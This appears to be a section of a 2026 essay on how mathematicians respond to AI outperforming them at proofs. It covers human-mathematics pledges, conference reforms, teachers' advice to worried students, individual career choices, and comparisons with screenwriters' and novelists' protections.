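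William Thurston's early career suggests why it matters how mathematical results are released. As a young man, he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly and with so little explanation that other mathematicians left the area and it died, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. AI companies could now do the same to many areas at once. Funded study groups might prevent that, protecting understanding and some of the training that depends on it.

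Study groups for machine proofs would do less for people who grieve as Kirwin Hampshire does, because such groups turn mathematicians into readers of proofs. Some researchers will enjoy this, as many already enjoy reading one another's papers. Others will feel like the cancer specialists who feared becoming "AI babysitters".

### Refusing

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced itself on 12 September as a way to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". It has working groups on teaching, hiring and journals. Members publicly promise not to work for commercial AI companies or publish AI-written text. They can also join an "AI-free caucus" and promise not to use AI in their research at all. This last pledge is meant to affirm "the inherent value of human mathematics" (Association for Human Mathematics, *Members*).

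The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release the next day. In *Statements* (2026), its communications group wrote that publishing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The group also accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advisers' position. That accusation is fair about the testing, but the advisers had also asked for prompt release.

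By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had promised to do research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The medallists' statement, which required no commitment, had attracted about eight times as many people as the association and twelve times as many as the caucus. The gap may partly reflect how well known the medallists are, but refusing AI also has a disadvantage, because a postdoctoral researcher who does without it competes for jobs with people who use it.

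The caucus pledge addresses meaning more directly than anything in the Leiden Declaration or the advisers' recommendations. A member keeps the experience of working something out unaided and can be sure that the work is her own. But a company that hasn't taken the pledge may solve her problem before she does.

Theoretical computer scientists are considering how to change what their field rewards. On 4 December, in his introduction to Braverman's essay on owning mathematics, Scott Aaronson asked readers to fill in a survey about how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should adapt now that machines prove theorems better than people. He did so at the request of three colleagues, Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so what FOCS accepts affects who gets credit and jobs. The organisers have no results yet.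 If the conference began to accept good explanations of known theorems, it might also give people a reason to write them.

None of these measures pays mathematicians' salaries. Two members of the Leiden group told Understanding AI about a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If governments act on that argument, journals and conferences will have little influence over how many mathematicians there are.

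### What teachers tell students

In February 2026 a young person hoping for a research career wrote to the blog Computational Complexity. The writer accepted that AI wouldn't take away the pleasure of understanding, but asked whether science would lose "a part of its magic" if a machine were much better at solving problems, since the struggle was perhaps the most fascinating part. The same letter seems to have reached Hairer, who would be one of the 25 medallists seven months later. He told the New York Times that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea.

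The blog's reply, Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), was more careful. The blogger compared AI to a graduate student early in their career and wrongly expected change to come "slower rather than faster". But the advice to take up research and "be ready to pivot" has held up better than Hairer's reassurance, because it didn't depend on AI being unable to do certain things. The blogger had less to say about the question of magic, writing that people enjoy mathematics for different reasons and that all of these would "evolve".

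The tone had changed by October, when *Letter to a worried student* (Madore, 2026) told a student who was thinking of leaving mathematics that the whole community was extremely concerned and that "I certainly can't promise you anything". Madore, who teaches at Télécom Paris, blames AI companies for collecting problems "like trophies" and mathematicians for caring too much about hard problems and the glory of solving them. He hopes that research will turn towards interesting questions and elegant explanation. He would understand if the student left, but thinks that driving promising students away would be the greatest harm AI has done to mathematics.

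Other teachers focus on how students should work. Siktar (2026), in *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship*, asks students to keep a detailed record of which models they used, and wants supervisors to set rules that leave room for "offline" thinking. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, rejects the idea that society should distribute money according to who or what produces the most mathematical truth, since by that reasoning even an inanimate object could apply. He holds that mathematics is by definition something people do, which gives students a reason to keep doing it whatever machines achieve, as long as someone agrees to fund them.

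Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto drew a much bleaker conclusion. On 23 July, just after receiving a Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving his professorship to join OpenAI's safety team. He said he was "quite confident" that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. When a high-school reporter asked what to tell anxious students, he advised them to keep learning, because nobody knows how the world will turn out, but he didn't expect the profession to survive in its present form. Yu Deng, who also received the medal then, told the reporter that the joy of studying mathematics wouldn't change. Deng signed the medallists' warning in September, but he may not have changed his mind, since the warning also said that AI could deepen understanding.

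Advice to individuals can't sustain a profession if supervisors leave or stop recruiting. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* argues that graduate students "have never only been workers". Training them is how a field passes on its judgment. A department that replaced them with software would save money at first but later have nobody who could tell which results mattered.

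### Individual choices

Tsimerman's move is the best-documented change of career. According to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026), he regards AI safety as the most important issue of our time and thinks a machine-learning company is the best place to work on it. He is therefore acting mainly on a fear about survival rather than a loss of meaning. The new job presumably also gives him a problem on which he feels needed, which mathematics might soon have stopped doing. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics would break their first promise if they made the same move.

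Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, stayed and works without AI. He endorsed the Leiden Declaration with a note, quoted by The Next Web, saying that he is "pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI" and generally avoids reading AI-written text. The Danish engineer who begins each day by writing some code by hand has made a similar choice on a smaller scale. The choice is easier for Scholze than for most people because he has a secure post and a reputation for building theories.

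Idrissi (2026), who teaches in Paris, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses AI for nearly everything, including attempts at his main theorems. He sees no good reason why a machine should be allowed to prove a minor lemma but not the main result. He has finally started on ideas he had been noting down for years. He is enthusiastic about some of the tools but extremely concerned about AI's wider effects. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University who pays $200 a month for an AI agent, sets a limit that Idrissi doesn't, deciding what a project is about and which methods to use before he asks for help. He wants AI to speed up his own ideas "rather than replace" them. In workplace studies, too, people lost less when they stayed active and made the decisions themselves.

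Some people change how they think about AI. In *Thinking Hard Above AI*, Bumpus (2026) writes that he has always wanted to contribute to what he calls "The Great Conversation" with those around him and those who came before. An article by four researchers persuaded him that language models are a cultural and social technology, and that it is a mistake to call them intelligent agents. On that view, a person who consults a model is still hearing from other people indirectly, which might reassure Josephine Yu. The view would be harder to apply to a long proof that no human has followed.

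Mathematicians have also turned to one another. The blog Proofs and Prompts, which published several of these statements, ran a week of posts in October for people applying for doctoral and postdoctoral places. Hairer says thoughtful discussions with colleagues over the past few months have encouraged him. He avoids the word "career" when writing about the people affected, because mathematics is "so much more" than that for many of them.

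### Contracts and labels in creative work

Screenwriters have won firmer protection than mathematicians. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios couldn't require writers to use AI, had to tell them if material they were given was AI-generated, and couldn't count AI-generated text as a writer's work for credit. These terms protected pay and credit, and let writers keep doing the part of the job they cared about. The guild won them because the studios needed its members. OpenAI needs much less from mathematicians, but it does want their advice and approval, so the Association for Human Mathematics asks its members to withhold both.

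Novelists have no single employer to strike against, so the Authors Guild offers them a label. Since January 2025, writers have been able to put a "Human Authored" mark on a book after declaring that they wrote it themselves. They may use AI for minor help such as spelling. The scheme relies on the author's word. The mark could help sales, since readers rate poems more highly when they believe a person wrote them, and some authors may be glad to make the declaration. But it only identifies the book as human-written, so it doesn't help writers who no longer see any point in writing.

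### Whether any of it helps

Nobody has measured whether signing a declaration, refusing AI or changing field relieves existential distress. The evidence consists of what people say about their own choices, and people who regret a choice are less likely to publish an essay about it. The therapies psychiatrists propose are also untested on this kind of distress. Experts offer plenty of advice, but it is no better supported. In *Work Quake* (Hutson, Downes and colleagues), a collection of essays from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, one contributor suggests that people without jobs might find self-worth in spiritual practice, other cultures or friendship. Another, Stephen Downes, says that self-worth "won't be a problem" because people adapt.

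The Association for Human Mathematics could find out more at little cost. If all 1,008 members answered a questionnaire on meaning in life, comparing the 654 who do without AI with the other 354 would reliably detect a difference as small as about a fifth of a standard deviation. But members chose their group, and those who love working unaided may already have had a stronger sense of purpose. The association would learn more by surveying new members when they join and again six months later, along with mathematicians who never joined. Even then, a person who felt better after six months might just have got used to the news about AI.
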